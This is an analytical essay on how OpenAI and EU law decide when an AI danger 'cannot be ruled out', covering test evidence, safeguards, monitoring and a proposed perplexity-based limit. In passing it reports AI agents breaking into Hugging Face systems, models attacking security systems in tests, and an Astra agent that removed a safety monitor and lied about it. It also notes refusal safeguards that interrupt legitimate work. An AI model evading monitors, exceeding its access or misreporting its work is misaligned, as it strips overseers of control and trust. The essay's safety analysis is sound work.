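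In its statement, OpenAI was thus reporting that Astra had passed tests that most harmless models used to fail. Pascal's mugger can also say that nobody can rule out his magic powers, but he has never agreed to a test he could fail. RAND's conclusion that it "cannot rule out" extinction through pathogens falls between these two cases, because the team had looked for an obstacle to extinction but had no system to test.

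The response was limited too. OpenAI moved work into safer environments, monitored the model more closely and ran further tests that could have cleared it. A measure like this has a low break-even probability because it is a relatively small burden and can end within weeks. But the evidence available on 7 August would have been a poor argument for abandoning Astra permanently.

### The company that sets the tests

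OpenAI writes the definition of Critical, designs most of the tests and judges the results. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave it considerable room for interpretation. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management can reject it, though a board committee oversees the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

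One worry is that a company in a race will find its own models safe. OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about Astra, to its own disadvantage in some respects, although announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence for the worry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that nobody was monitoring the model that broke in because the company had underestimated what it could do. A rule that applies safeguards when a developer can't rule out a danger helps only if the developer recognises that the danger might exist.

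Outside testers could help with this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to material such as unreleased models, source code and training data. They will mainly study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring works. That would address the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, but it isn't an independent ruling on whether a model is Critical, and OpenAI chose the assessors. ITPro also reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit could produce evidence that OpenAI didn't choose to publish, but so far the attorney general's claim is an allegation.

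### When nothing can be ruled out

Tests become less useful for ruling out a danger as models improve. Suppose models below the Critical level now pass the test in the earlier example 95 percent of the time instead of half the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of Critical by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so it is almost no evidence either way. A failure would still be informative, but hardly any model fails. Unless researchers keep inventing harder tests, they will eventually be unable to rule out the danger for any new model.

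OpenAI makes it even harder to rule out a danger by treating any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The rule is sound, but if a company applied it without limit, no test could ever clear a model. In practice, someone has to decide how much hidden ability is credible, and the framework gives no figure for that.

If developers can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they have to show that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI is moving in this direction. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument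 of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

The evidence for safeguards is also limited. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems, as its agents had done at Hugging Face. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra's true rate is zero. If there were 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of a perfect record. OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

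OpenAI therefore used different standards of proof in August and September. In August it applied safeguards because it couldn't exclude a danger. In September it decided to release Astra, although it couldn't exclude harm, because it believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk". The two decisions are consistent, since no useful product would pass a test that required excluding all harm. But the decision to release Astra depends entirely on what "sufficiently" means, and OpenAI gives no probability that would make it more exact.

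### What the precautions cost

OpenAI gave most users Astra without its most advanced cyber functions. It limited these at first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a fifth as many attempts succeeded as with Sol, though other safeguards may catch some of these.

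OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow or interrupt legitimate work, including some tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If a hospital's security team can't use Astra to find a flaw, an attacker with a different tool may find it first. A precaution can therefore add to the danger it is supposed to reduce, which is a reason to give trusted defenders access sooner than everyone else.

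Monitoring during research is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and says that the new security requirements caused great expense and delay. A competitor can save this money by skipping these steps. To account for this, the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

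The clause has some logic, because a restriction removes less of the risk when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry, so the condition about overall risk has to be more than a formality.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" in European law

The European Union's AI Act also has to separate dangers worth assessing from those that are merely conceivable. It defines the systemic risk of a general-purpose AI model partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", and its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" repeats the phrase, describing misuse that may result from reasonably foreseeable behaviour.

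Other areas of law also use the phrase, usually to mean what a sensible person in the same position could have anticipated. An effect can be foreseeable without being probable, such as a fire at a factory that stores petrol. The standard also depends on what a developer ought to know, so a company can't make a danger unforeseeable by declining to look for it. "Cannot rule out" lacks this advantage because it depends on which tests a company has chosen to run.

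The EU's Code of Practice turns the phrase into a procedure for developers who sign the code. They identify systemic risks and write scenarios describing how each could come about. They then gather evidence, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from the research organisation, follows the same broad sequence. A foreseeable risk therefore qualifies for discussion, but whether it calls for action depends on whether the developer finds the remaining risk acceptable.

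The law also covers dangers that OpenAI's criteria had excluded. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risks did not fit the criteria. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI includes both in the document it wrote for regulators. That document also sets a much lower severity threshold than the Preparedness Framework, counting risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

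However, a company can meet the duty to write a scenario for a danger long before it has a test for deciding when to act. OpenAI, for example, calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says the same of its levels for loss of control, apart from self-improvement.

### A limit without a named danger

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that meet all five criteria. Nobody can document a causal pathway for a harm that hasn't been described. The unforeseen side effects of new drugs pose the same problem.

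In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a limit that could cover such dangers. It would be based on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA, he reported scores on a logarithmic scale of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more at around 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

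One can argue for a limit of this kind without explaining how a catastrophe would happen. The argument is that new abilities have appeared as the score fell, which is a reason to expect *some* surprise but not a harmful one. It is therefore more like the case for monitoring a new drug than like the evidence from Astra's attacks on a browser. That is enough to justify closer testing near the limit, but not, by itself, a ban on crossing it.

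The measure also has practical problems, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different test texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without any change in its score. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed limit, but they don't specify who would enforce this.
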